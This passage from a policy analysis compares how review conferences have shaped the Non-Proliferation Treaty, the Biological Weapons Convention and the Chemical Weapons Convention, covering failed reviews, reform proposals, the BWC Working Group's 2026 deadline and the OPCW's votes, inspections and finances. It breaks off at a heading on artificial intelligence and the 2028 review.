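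The review conferences produced promises and gave states a regular occasion to ask about them. But when governments wanted new binding duties, they used a smaller body or made an agreement that unwilling states could stay out of. Supporters of the review process can reasonably argue that debate at the conferences helped build demand for these changes. The timing suggests that the discovery in Iraq mattered more, since the IAEA began its main reforms soon afterwards.

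### Does repeated failure weaken the treaty?

Viet called the third failure "disastrous for this regime". Elbahtimy argues that a treaty depends on its members' continued political support as well as its text, and that three failures show members increasingly disagree about the NPT's purpose. Hanson (2026), in *The 2026 Review Conference on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, warns that the NPT could become irrelevant unless the nuclear powers credibly recommit to disarmament. On this view, the damage builds slowly as non-nuclear governments see less reason to defend a bargain that the nuclear powers are neglecting.

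Others consider a final document a poor measure of how well the treaty is working. The lawyers' group LCNP (2022) concluded that the 2022 failure set back practical disarmament very little, and that the real problem was the nuclear powers' failure to keep earlier promises. Mukhatzhanova did not expect a sudden collapse, but she thought members would increasingly question the purpose of the process.

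Membership figures give some support to the second view. The NPT had 97 parties at the end of 1975, 114 in 1980, 133 in 1985 and 141 in 1990. It gained 17 members in the five years after the successful 1975 conference, 19 after the failed 1980 conference and only eight after the successful 1985 conference. The surge before 1995 had several other causes, but failed reviews clearly did not stop states from joining.

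A successful review conference did not keep every party in the treaty either. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003, less than three years after the parties had adopted the 13 steps, though there is no reason to think the review caused it to leave.

These comparisons are less helpful for judging the present. Nearly every country now belongs to the NPT, so membership can no longer rise much, and the treaty had never before had three failed reviews in a row. The evidence of erosion would be stronger if governments cited the broken disarmament bargain when they refused inspections, resisted new safeguards or prepared to withdraw. For now, the failures are better evidence of hostility between governments than of the treaty's imminent collapse. The final 2026 draft required less of the nuclear powers than the treaty does, which suggests that agreement alone would have done little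 for disarmament.

### Proposals to reform the process

The most developed proposal would make the five nuclear powers answer questions about their disarmament. Viet's third revision gave each a session at every review conference to discuss its national report, with the UN collecting questions in advance. The final draft limited these sessions to the next review cycle and moved them to a "private plenary", which would probably have excluded civil society. BASIC's *Reporting Practices in the NPT* (2026) traces the growing demand for such reports since 1995 and sets out ways to improve them.

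In the closing session, the United States suggested adopting the paragraphs on the review process as a separate decision. Japan agreed, but Russia and China opposed adopting one part of the package alone. In 2022, after the main document failed, the parties had used a separate decision to save a working group on reform, which has not yet produced a result. The last preparatory meeting before the 2026 conference also ended without a decision on reform, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations* (2026).

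UNIDIR's more modest lesson from past successes is that the parties should be flexible about the form of an outcome. They could adopt separate decisions, as in 1995, or record disagreements about the past and agree only on future action, as in 2010. This would make agreement easier, though it would not make governments keep their promises. Chatham House recommends that conferences stop trying to judge active crises such as the wars in Iran and Ukraine. That would remove the immediate cause of the last two failures, but a review that ignored attacks on safeguarded facilities or breaches of safeguards would omit some of the most important events in the treaty's operation.

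The Netherlands and several other states proposed holding two preparatory meetings instead of three and the next review conference in 2030. Rauf, who helped draft the 1995 reforms, objected that this would contradict the decision that set up the meetings and would give members less time to question the nuclear powers. In his view, the process lacks political will, which a new schedule would not supply. The proposal found too little support. The next review conference will meet in New York in 2031, after preparatory meetings in 2028, 2029 and 2030.

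## The Biological Weapons Convention: reviews and the meetings between them

When the NPT's review conferences deadlocked, governments could still tighten inspections through the IAEA. The BWC has no such agency, so its parties have worked almost entirely through review conferences and the meetings those conferences set up. In nine reviews they have clarified what the treaty bans and agreed to send each other annual declarations about their laboratories. They also spent a decade trying and failing to agree on how to check compliance.

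### A short ban with a broad definition

The BWC opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975 with 46 parties, a number that had grown to 183 by March 2021. It was the first multilateral disarmament treaty to ban an entire category of weapons. The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited the use of biological weapons in war, and the BWC added nine more prohibitions, according to Sims's *New Hope after the Sixth Review Conference of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2007). Governments may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain the weapons, transfer them to anyone, or assist, encourage or induce others to make them. The text does not mention research.

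Article I bans any biological agent or toxin of a type or in a quantity that has no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may keep a small culture of anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but a government that grows tonnes of the same bacteria without a medical reason breaks the treaty. This test, which diplomats call the general purpose criterion, applies even to organisms that nobody had imagined in 1972, whereas a list of named germs would have gone out of date. But it also makes violations hard to prove, because the same fermenter can produce a vaccine or a weapon, and an observer has to work out which its owner intends.

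Governments have few means of finding out whether others are breaching the BWC. Under Article V they promise to consult one another about problems. Under Article VI a party that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. The BWC has no inspectorate, unlike the later chemical weapons treaty. Sims (2003), in *Biological Disarmament Diplomacy in The Doldrums*, blames the United States and the Soviet Union, which weakened the draft in bilateral talks between April and August 1971.

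The reviews under Article XII give the parties a way to keep the ban current with science without amending it. Revill and colleagues describe the results of the first eight conferences:

| Review | Main results |
|---|---|
| 1980 | An agreement to hold further reviews, and recognition that any party may request a consultative meeting |
| 1986 | The first confidence-building measures, and a statement that the ban covers artificially created agents |
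| 1991 | More confidence-building measures, and an expert study of verification |
| 1996 | Support for negotiating a protocol, and a call for national measures against terrorist use |
| 2001–02 | No final declaration, but three years of annual meetings |
| 2006 | A small support unit and a second programme of meetings |
| 2011 | A third programme, with three standing topics |
| 2016 | Renewal of the support unit, but no agreed programme |
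| 2022 | A Working Group on strengthening the convention |

### What the reviews added to the ban

The parties' most durable achievement is their set of additional understandings on the treaty's articles, several of which concern new science. In 1986 the second review conference confirmed that Article I applies to all agents and toxins, whether natural or artificially created. The conferences also kept a list of fields that caused concern, which by 1996 included genetic engineering and the study of genomes.

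In 2006 some governments wanted to lengthen the list, and the Netherlands argued that it should mention nanotechnology. But readers might take a longer list as complete and assume that anything missing from it was allowed. The conference replaced the list with one sentence that applies Article I to all developments in the life sciences and other relevant fields. It also corrected a 1991 change in word order that had left some doubt about whether the ban covered every synthetic organism.

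The fourth review conference, in 1996, also stated the understanding that any hostile use of biological agents by a party would in effect violate Article I, because a state can't use a weapon it has neither made nor kept. Article I itself forbids governments to make or keep biological weapons but not to use them, since the Geneva Protocol already prohibited use. Many countries, however, had joined the Protocol while reserving a right to retaliate in kind.

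The parties also extended the treaty to cover terrorists. In 1986 they accepted a Finnish proposal that the ban on transfers covers any recipient, including groups within a country. In the mid-1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to develop biological weapons, and in 1996 the parties agreed that national measures under Article IV should exclude the use of such weapons by terrorists and criminals. In 2006 they called on every member to control access to dangerous agents and toxins.

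These statements probably carry some legal weight. Under the International Law Commission's test, a common understanding counts in interpreting a treaty only if the parties are aware of it and accept it. A declaration that delegates debated article by article and adopted without objection largely meets that test. The understandings on science and on use changed little for law-abiding governments, because the original wording was already broad. They mainly made it harder for a government to claim later that a new technique fell outside the ban. Governments had more to do under the 2006 call to secure laboratories, but it reads as a recommendation and each country decides how to carry it out.

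Review conferences usually reaffirm earlier understandings, but a single government can object. In 2006 the conference president, Masood Khan of Pakistan, proposed a phrase recognising the "enduring value" of previous declarations. The United States had it removed because it did not want to endorse again the parties' 1996 statement that effective verification could reinforce the convention. Sims found that little was lost, since the conference reaffirmed the most important understandings one at a time and omitted only those on verification.

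### Declarations that most governments did not send

The confidence-building measures of 1986 are annual exchanges of information, intended to reassure other governments that a country's biological work is peaceful. They drew partly on European security talks in the same decade, which had produced similar measures for armies. Parties agreed to report on their high-containment laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease, and relevant publications, conferences and exchanges of scientists. Experts met in 1987 to draw up the forms. In 1991 the third review conference added vaccine factories, national laws, research on defence against biological weapons, and any past research on using them to the list.

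The confidence-building measures are politically binding, so every party is supposed to take part, but in 2006 only roughly 50 of 155 did. Governments have been even less willing to report on how they carry out the treaty as a whole. For the 2011 review, 36 parties contributed to the background paper on compliance. For the 2016 review only 29 did, although membership had grown.

A declaration can still be useful. If a government has listed its high-containment laboratories and another country discovers one missing from the list, that country can ask about it specifically. But a government with a secret weapons programme can leave it off the form, and nobody has the authority to check. In 2006 the European Union and a group of Latin American states wanted the next round of meetings to improve the system. The United States opposed this, and the parties moved some of the reporting online and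 postponed nearly everything else to 2011.

### Ten years of work on a protocol

The early reviews took place amid accusations of violations, and the parties reached agreement on their declarations by leaving out the most serious breaches of the treaty. In 1979 anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and delegates to the 1980 review put off the matter until they had agreed on their final declaration. In 1986 the United States accused the Soviet Union of producing and using toxins in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan, which the Soviet delegation denied. The Soviet Union had kept a large secret weapons programme, as President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged in 1992. Iraq also admitted to violations, which the 1996 conference left out of its final document to preserve agreement.

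The third review conference, in 1991, set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study verification from a technical standpoint. VEREX met in 1992 and 1993 and concluded that some measures could be useful "to varying degrees" in raising confidence that governments were complying. A special conference in 1994 created the Ad Hoc Group, open to all parties, to draft proposals to strengthen the treaty. The group began work in January 1995, and from July 1997 it negotiated the text of a legally binding protocol.

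The protocol was meant as a package. Western governments mostly wanted declarations and investigations. Many developing countries wanted more help with peaceful biology under Article X, and relief from export controls. They particularly disliked the Australia Group, an informal arrangement through which mostly Western suppliers coordinate controls on sensitive materials and equipment. Pharmaceutical companies had reservations about the kind of inspections in the draft. By 1999 the talks had slowed, and delegations still disagreed widely about investigations, declarations and trade.

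In 2001 the group's chairman replaced the heavily bracketed draft with a compromise text. China, Cuba, Indonesia, Iran, Libya, Pakistan and Sri Lanka objected in May to switching to the new text. On 25 July the United States rejected both the text and the whole approach, which it considered incapable of fulfilling the group's mandate. The talks collapsed, and the delegations could not agree on a report of their proceedings.

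The experts' findings partly supported the American position. VEREX had suggested that verification could raise confidence, which is a weaker claim than saying it would catch a determined violator, and a treaty that depends on intent is unusually hard to police. But the findings also supported the protocol's defenders, who could reply that some information was better than none. Several other delegations wanted to continue without the United States, but the group worked by consensus, so they never found out whether they could have finished.

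### The last day of the 2001 review

The fifth review conference opened on 19 November 2001, four months after the collapse and weeks after letters containing anthrax killed people in the United States. John Bolton, the US under secretary of state for arms control, began by naming countries that the US government believed were violating the treaty. Delegates still worked through most of a final declaration. They largely agreed to support disease surveillance by the World Health Organization, to make violations a crime in national law, and to promote a code of conduct for scientists.

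The conference was due to end on Friday 7 December. Less than two hours before the close, the United States made a new proposal, according to Rissanen's report from Geneva, *Anger After The Ambush*. Under it, the parties would meet every year from November 2002 to assess progress and consider new measures. They could set up expert groups, but these could not negotiate. In exchange, the conference would end the Ad Hoc Group's mandate.

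No other country supported ending the mandate, and the United States had not warned its closest allies. European Union delegates were so upset that they reportedly skipped a meeting of the Western Group, the caucus they shared with the United States. To avoid outright failure, the parties adjourned the conference until 11 November 2002. Bolton defended the timing to reporters, saying the last day is "when you negotiate", as Brugger recounts in *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End*.

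A State Department official told Brugger that the proposal had not been the main obstacle. According to the official, the conference was already in trouble over how to describe violations and over demands for a way to overturn refusals to export biotechnology. Iran led the opposition to American wording on violations. The official also said that some European and non-aligned governments then used the proposal as an excuse to blame Washington.

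Both disputes were real, but Rissanen reported encouraging progress that same day on the wording about violations. The United States had softened its text from a demand that guilty countries end their weapons programmes to an expression of "grave concern" about compliance. The conference might have failed even without the proposal, but the proposal made agreement impossible that evening, and a government that wanted a declaration would have had little reason to introduce it so late.

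### Meetings that could discuss but not decide

By September 2002 the United States had hardened its position and told its allies that it wanted a very short resumed session and no further multilateral meetings under the convention until 2006. The conference president, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, spent the year travelling between capitals to find a proposal the United States would accept. In November he presented a one-page decision on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. India, Iran, Pakistan, Mexico and Cuba objected, but the Western Group refused to discuss changes. The parties adopted the decision within a week and, for the first time, ended a review without a final declaration.

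Tóth's decision created the first intersessional programme. Each year from 2003 to 2005, experts would meet for two weeks and the states parties for one. They could "discuss, and promote common understanding and effective action" on that year's topics, but they could not vote or negotiate binding agreements. The five topics drew heavily on American proposals. Meier points out in *Bare-Bones Multilateralism at the BWC* that the topics left out compliance, transparency and the scientific developments that could lead to new weapons.

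Later conferences renewed the arrangement with different topics:

| Programme | What the meetings discussed |
|---|---|
| 2003–2005 | National laws and the security of pathogens, then responses to alleged attacks and disease surveillance, then codes of conduct for scientists |
| 2007–2010 | Six topics, including national implementation, laboratory safety, the education of scientists, and help for countries that allege an attack |
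| 2012–2015 | Three topics every year: cooperation, science and technology, and national implementation |
| 2018–2020 | A wider set, including science and technology and the convention's institutions |

The annual meetings between reviews nearly ended at the 2006 review conference. Some officials thought the first programme of meetings had been an emergency measure, and European governments had to persuade the United States that more were worthwhile. Britain and France, on behalf of the European Union, proposed letting the annual meetings take decisions by consensus. The United States refused, so the meetings could only pass their conclusions to the next review conference. A question raised in 2007 might therefore have to wait until 2011 for a decision, even if no government disagreed.

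The 2006 conference also created the Implementation Support Unit. Its staff were to organise meetings, handle the annual declarations and help persuade more countries to join. Sims would have gone further and set up an oversight committee, scientific and legal panels and a standing secretariat. These bodies would have expired at each review conference unless the parties renewed them. Governments that feared a permanent organisation might have found this easier to accept, but the conference did not consider the proposal.

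The unit has struggled for money since. In 2011 a plan to enlarge it from three people to five failed on the last day, when a few European governments refused to support the higher budget. Late payments by members shortened the 2018 annual meeting, and in November 2020 unpaid contributions were $277,000. This is a very small sum for 183 governments, so the arrears reflect low priority more than inability to pay.

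The 2016 review produced the weakest result since 2002. Graham Pearson, a veteran observer of the convention, said it was the best prepared of all the reviews but called its outcome "disappointingly meagre". Governments had submitted 39 working papers by August, three months before the conference. At the conference, they renewed the support unit and refined the understanding on assistance to countries under attack. But some states objected to further changes, and the parties could agree only to keep meeting once a year. They put off deciding what those meetings would cover until their December 2017 meeting. Russia, Britain and the United States jointly appealed for a new programme before that meeting, and the parties then agreed on one.

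The need to renew the meetings at each review helps explain these results. A government that would be content with fewer meetings can refuse to agree to any unless the agenda is narrower, as the United States did in 2002.

### Did the meetings replace negotiation?

Meier argued that the 2002 decision kept the appearance of multilateral diplomacy but removed most of its content. Any state could veto a conclusion, and the agenda left out the subjects that most needed international agreement. If the meetings stayed so narrow, they would seem irrelevant and appear to confirm the Bush administration's view that multilateral approaches do not work. Sims agreed that the process was "severely constrained" and did nothing to give the convention the institutions it lacked.

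Sims also thought the other governments had given in too easily. The rules allowed them to overrule the United States by a two-thirds majority, and he helped make sure ambassadors knew this. They could at least have completed the declaration, which was 75 or 95 per cent finished, depending on the estimate. After they declined to call a vote in 2002, he expected other countries to treat the consensus rule as a veto too. Events in 2016 suggest he was right. But a vote could not have forced the United States to accept inspections, and a protocol without it would have left out one of the largest biotechnology industries.

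The United States ended the negotiation in July 2001, before the first programme began, so the charge that talk replaced negotiation does not fit the order of events for that programme. By September 2002, the United States wanted no meetings at all. Sims himself thought the programme's most important feature was that it kept the United States inside a multilateral process.

The meetings also had some results. After the 2005 discussions on codes of conduct, the 2006 review adopted new paragraphs on the responsibilities of scientists and on encouraging whistle-blowers. India, which had doubted the value of the programme, said experience had changed its mind. After the parties began a coordinated effort to recruit the remaining countries, membership rose from 155 in 2007 to 183 in 2021, although some of the new members might have joined anyway.

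The later programmes are harder to defend. By 2006 the immediate crisis had passed, yet the parties kept most of the same restrictions. Nobody tried to revive the Ad Hoc Group, even though its mandate had never formally ended. Non-aligned countries and Russia continued to call for a binding instrument, while Britain argued in 2019 that an all-or-nothing approach to the protocol was "a recipe for indefinite inaction". Both positions allowed discussion to continue for years without anyone drafting a text.

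Science provides the best test, because Article XII expressly requires the parties to review it. In 2011 Sims wrote that no conference had ever reviewed it successfully, and Revill and colleagues saw no significant improvement in that year's review or the next. Only five governments contributed to the background paper on science in 2001, and ten in 2006. Science became a standing topic at the annual meetings from 2012, but by 2016 four years of discussion had not produced a better review. Almost everyone wanted one, and governments as far apart as Iran, Russia, Britain and the United States had all submitted papers on how to achieve it, but they could not agree on who should sit on a scientific body or what it should produce.

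### The Working Group and its 2026 deadline

The previous conference had scheduled the ninth review for no later than 2021, but the COVID-19 pandemic delayed it, according to the final document of the Ninth BWC Review Conference (2022). The review ended on 16 December 2022 with what CBW Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) calls "consensus by deletion" and "consensus by deferral". Delegates cut the passages they could not agree on, including every reference to the pandemic, and left the main decisions to a new Working Group.

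The Working Group replaced the meetings of experts and had a stronger mandate. *BWC Review Conference Dispatch* (Mackby and Katakam, 2023) reports that it could recommend specific measures, including legally binding ones. The conference gave it seven topics: international cooperation, science and technology, confidence-building, compliance and verification, national implementation, assistance to countries under attack, and the convention's organisation and finances. This put verification on the agenda for the first time since 2001.

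The conference also proposed two permanent mechanisms, one to review science and technology and the other to support cooperation and assistance. UNIDIR's *What's Next?* notes that both ended up far weaker than in earlier drafts. The parties decided only "to develop with a view to establishing" the mechanisms (quoted in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025) and asked the group to recommend how.

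In the draft delegates have since negotiated, the science mechanism would have a Review Group to discuss developments and a smaller Reporting Committee. The mechanism would report to the parties every year and compile its findings for each review conference. This would address the weakness in Article XII, because governments would no longer have to assess five years of developments in biology in a three-week meeting. The cooperation mechanism would have an advisory group of all the parties, a smaller steering group and a trust fund. Developing countries have sought a similar mechanism since the protocol talks, and delegations have treated the two mechanisms as a pair that must balance.

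#### From half a draft to 93.5 per cent

The Working Group hoped to adopt its report in December 2025 but ran out of time with about half of the text agreed, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025). The chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, had started with a 29-page draft, and delegates had reached only page 21 by the close. They spent almost all of the last day on the cooperation mechanism, especially on who would sit on its steering group. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, complained that Iran repeatedly reopened points on which no other delegation agreed with it. He also noticed that hardly anyone asked whether the mechanism would attract new money. He thought it would be a paper exercise if it only redirected funds that donors would have given anyway.

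The annual meetings of states parties offered no alternative. Since 2022 they had done little more than schedule the following year's work, because Russia's objection to the terms on which observers could attend had prevented the parties from adopting rules of procedure.

Meyer called an extra session for February 2026 and limited each delegation to three minutes for its first comment on a paragraph and two minutes for its second. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) describes few major advances but closer positions on many points. The extra week was taken from the time planned for August, which left ten working days for the rest of the year. By then the group had spent 50 days on substantive work.

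Delegates mark draft text green once they have agreed on it in a formal meeting, and yellow if they have agreed only in informal talks. When the August session ended, the support unit calculated that 93.5 per cent of the draft was green or yellow, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The section on confidence-building measures was complete and most of the science mechanism was settled, but controls on transfers were still in dispute. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a familiar division between states that want easier access to biological materials and technology and states that want to keep their right to refuse transfers.

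The figure of 93.5 per cent may exaggerate how close the parties are, because it measures the quantity of agreed text, and the remaining passages are the ones that months of talks have failed to settle. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that the agreed paragraphs are also provisional, since no government has to stand by them if the whole report fails. The unfinished declaration of December 2001 may have been as close to complete when the conference broke up. In recent sessions Iran and Russia have raised most of the objections. A week before the August session, ministers from the two countries met and promised closer cooperation in several forums, including the BWC.

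The verification section, though nearly complete, is also modest. The paragraphs that delegates settled in August concern what future discussions of verification might cover. Even if the parties adopt the whole report, on verification they will have agreed only to resume talks that stopped in 2001, without inspections or a draft protocol. The two mechanisms would be a bigger change because they would be the convention's first standing bodies besides the support unit.

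Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 review, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie doubted that many governments would pay for another four years of meetings if that happened, and found it hard to see what the 2027 review could achieve. Some delegates had begun to talk privately about working through the Geneva Protocol instead. It would suit investigations of alleged attacks, and it has no equivalent of Article X, so nobody would have to balance one mechanism against the other. But it bans only use, so it would be a weak basis for overseeing laboratories or stockpiles.

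UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, scheduled the Working Group's tenth and last session for 7–11 December 2026 in Geneva. On the opening day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to agree on the report that week so that the next review could adopt it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. The outcome is pending. The annual meeting of states parties, on 14–16 December, is due to choose the dates of the Tenth Review Conference in 2027.

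## The Chemical Weapons Convention after the stockpiles were destroyed

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has the institutions that the BWC's parties never managed to create. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Since it entered into force in April 1997, its members have run an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW has 193 members. Its Technical Secretariat employs the inspectors, and an Executive Council of 41 governments supervises their work. The Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has one vote, meets each year and takes the most important decisions.

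Under Article VIII, the conference should decide matters of substance by consensus where it can. If it cannot, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours to look for agreement, after which two thirds of the members present and voting can decide. Article VIII also provides for a review every five years. Each review is formally a special session of the same conference, so members could vote there too. By custom, however, they have decided matters of substance at reviews only by consensus, as CBW Events (2023) notes.

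### The five reviews

The parties have held reviews every five years since 2003, according to UNIDIR's *Preparing for Success at the Fifth Review Conference of the CWC* (2023). In 2003 they agreed on a political declaration and a longer assessment of how the treaty was working. They also called for plans to persuade the remaining states to join and to get members to pass the national laws the treaty requires. The Council and the annual conference adopted those plans the same year.

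According to Guthrie's *The Second Chemical Weapons Convention Review Conference*, the 2008 review began with two days of public debate and then moved behind closed doors, first to the Committee of the Whole and then to what delegates called the "other meeting". It too ended with an agreed report. The 2013 review also produced an agreed report, which expressed concern about possible chemical attacks in Syria. Syria could not object to the wording because it had not yet joined the treaty.

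Syria joined in September 2013, during its civil war, and declared a stockpile that other countries helped to destroy. The OPCW concluded that the declaration was incomplete and that chemical attacks were continuing. A joint UN-OPCW team identified some of the attackers, but its work ended in 2017 after Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed its renewal in the Security Council. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted, over Russia's objections, to have the organisation identify attackers itself.

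The fourth review opened that November amid this dispute. The Moscow Times (2018) reported that the day before, members had defeated a Russian-backed draft decision by 82 votes to 30 and were about to vote on the OPCW's budget for the first time. Some governments wanted the review's final document to condemn Syria's use of chemical weapons. Delegates could not agree on a text, and the review ended with only a report by its chair.

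The 2023 review failed over the same issue. The Council had set up a working group a year ahead to prepare, and it met 22 times, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Russia and Syria still denied that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons, and they blocked the outcome document because it mentioned such use, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC Review Conference Fails to Achieve Consensus*. Syria had lost its vote two years earlier, but this made little difference because the conference did not vote. The conference chair, Henk Cor van der Kwast of the Netherlands, blamed a lack of time, but the chair of the drafting committee reported that a "fundamental divergence of views" also remained.

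Before the 2023 review, some governments considered putting the final document to a vote, while others worried about the political consequences. CBW Events reports that 71 states endorsed a closing statement regretting the lack of consensus. If all 71 had voted for the draft, it would have passed unless more than 35 states opposed it. The parties therefore probably could have adopted a report by vote in 2023, but chose not to.

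### Decisions between the reviews

The main changes to the CWC's operation since 2018 came from ordinary and special sessions of the conference.

| Decision | Session | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria | Special session, June 2018 | 82 to 24, with 26 abstentions |
| Add Novichok-type nerve agents to the treaty's lists | Annual session, November 2019 | Consensus |
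| Suspend some of Syria's rights | Annual session, April 2021 | 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions |
| Declare aerosolised drugs inconsistent with law enforcement | Annual session, December 2021 | 85 to 10 |

Britain and 11 other countries requested the special session in a letter of 29 May 2018, and within weeks they had the support of more than 64 members, according to Sanders-Zakre's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (2018). SIPRI records that members defeated five amendments before approving the British draft. The draft needed two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, and received 77 per cent. If abstentions had counted, it would have received 62 per cent and failed.

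The new investigators have since issued five reports covering seven incidents, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). In the latest, they found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people. The mandate to identify attackers covers only Syria, and members would have to decide separately on any other country. The OPCW has confirmed, for instance, that battlefield samples from Ukraine contained CS, a tear gas that the treaty bans as a method of warfare, but it has not determined who used it.

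Novichoks are nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed. Attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, and Britain blamed Russia. The CWC already banned using any toxic chemical to harm people, including Novichoks. But Novichoks were not on the schedules, the treaty's three lists of chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection. In 2019 the treaty's members accepted two proposals to add such agents, one from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and the other from Russia. These were the first changes to the schedules since the treaty took effect.

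The conference suspended Syria's rights in 2021, the first such sanction against a member, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). It said it would restore them only when the director-general reported that Syria had completed a set of measures. President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successor began to cooperate. Syria had still not completed the measures by November 2025, but according to the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), members changed the condition and authorised the Council to restore the rights in light of any progress. The Council did so by consensus on 9 July 2026, with 67 countries sponsoring the decision, according to Taha's *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026). Because the conference meets annually, members could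 respond within a year of the change of government, rather than wait for the next review in 2028.

The December 2021 decision concerned drugs such as fentanyl, which act on the central nervous system. The CWC lets police use some chemicals, such as tear gas, and several governments feared that other states would use this exception to develop more dangerous weapons. In 2002 Russian forces ended a siege at a Moscow theatre by releasing an aerosol of fentanyl-type drugs, and more than 100 hostages died. Switzerland had called for formal discussions on such chemicals at the 2018 review, according to the Arms Control Association's *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference*. Three years later it asked the annual conference for a roll-call vote because consensus seemed impossible. The United States, Australia, Switzerland and 49 other countries sponsored the text,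 according to Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*.

### Does voting split the membership?

Critics of voting can point to several signs of division. The annual UN resolution supporting the CWC usually passed by consensus, but in November 2018 a General Assembly committee voted on it, with seven states opposed, CBW Events reported. *OPCW*, The Trench's summary of the 2021 session, says members voted on the OPCW's budget again that year and approved it by 102 to 12, with 18 abstentions. In November 2025 Russia lost an election to the Executive Council for the third time in a row, Particle News reported. Russia, which once held the largest declared stockpile, therefore has no vote in the body that oversees inspections.

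Russia also rejects the 2021 decision on aerosolised drugs. A Russian diplomat told TASS that the OPCW can take decisions only by consensus and that this one had no "legal or practical meaning". The first claim is wrong, because Article VIII expressly provides for a vote. Russia's argument about legal effect is stronger, because under the Vienna Convention a later agreement guides a treaty's interpretation if the parties share it, and ten parties voted against this decision. The BWC's additional understandings are stronger in that respect, because no party objected to them.

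The order of events suggests that voting revealed the split more than it caused it. Russia and Western governments were already deadlocked over Syria in the Security Council before the vote of June 2018. Members avoided voting on the final documents of the 2018 and 2023 reviews, and both reviews failed anyway. Members also reached agreement after contested votes, on Novichoks in 2019 and on Syria's rights in 2026. The OPCW had 193 members in both June 2018 and November 2025, so no member had left over the votes.

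A vote is most useful when the secretariat can carry out the decision without the objectors' help. While Assad's government refused to cooperate, investigators could still interview witnesses abroad and analyse samples. But they could not enter Syria until February 2025, after Assad fell, and suspending Syria's rights had not persuaded him to admit them. A majority vote also cannot make Russia open a laboratory that it denies having.

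### From destroying weapons to preventing them

The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023, years after the treaty's original deadline. The fifth review conference met two months earlier and could have set priorities for the years after destruction, but it agreed on nothing of substance. Governments have since set the OPCW's priorities through the Council, the annual conference and the budget. The review conferences mainly contributed groundwork, such as the secretariat's assessments of the treaty's operation and Switzerland's early work on aerosolised drugs.

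Some destruction work continues in China and Syria. By the end of January 2026, Japan had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 declared chemical weapons that it had abandoned in China. In Syria, inspectors have more than 100 suspected sites to examine, and as of March 2026, 19 of the 26 known problems with the country's declarations were unresolved. In January 2026, inspectors arrived at a base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, but learned that they had been removed a month earlier and reportedly scrapped. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

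#### Inspecting industry

Prevention depends heavily on inspecting the chemical industry, where a plant that makes pesticides or medicines may have equipment or ingredients suitable for weapons. The OPCW carried out 200 such inspections in 39 countries in 2025. Seventy were at plants handling scheduled chemicals, and 130 were at general chemical plants, which do not declare scheduled chemicals but might be able to make them.

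The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025) gives plans for 210 industry inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027. In 2014 the annual conference set the target of 241, and the organisation fell below it during the COVID-19 pandemic. In March the director-general, Fernando Arias, warned the Council that insecurity, rising travel costs and restrictions in several countries might prevent the OPCW from completing the 2026 inspections.

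More inspections would still miss some dangerous chemicals, because the schedules do not cover them all. In February 2026 five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died of epibatidine poisoning. Epibatidine is a toxin first found in a South American frog. Arias replied that any use of a toxic chemical to kill falls under the CWC, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory. This prohibition does not help inspectors find the poison beforehand.

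Drugs that act on the central nervous system present a similar problem. The 2021 decision condemned their aerosolised use by police but did not add them to the schedules or create new inspections. Arias told members in November 2025 that fentanyl was becoming faster, easier and cheaper to make, which threatened the verification system. Governments must declare the tear gases and other riot control agents they hold but need not accept regular inspections of them. Arias urged members to address these risks, and they could return to the subject at an ordinary session without waiting for a review.

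#### Staff and money

The OPCW's finances have not kept up with its new tasks. In October 2025 late payments, including some from major contributors, forced it to use up its working capital fund, which covers only about five weeks of activity when full. The proposed budget for 2026–27 included two new posts, one for AI, data science and knowledge management and one for biochemistry, but left most of the work in Syria to voluntary contributions. Such funding can stop abruptly. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz 2026) reports that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

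### Artificial intelligence and the 2028 review

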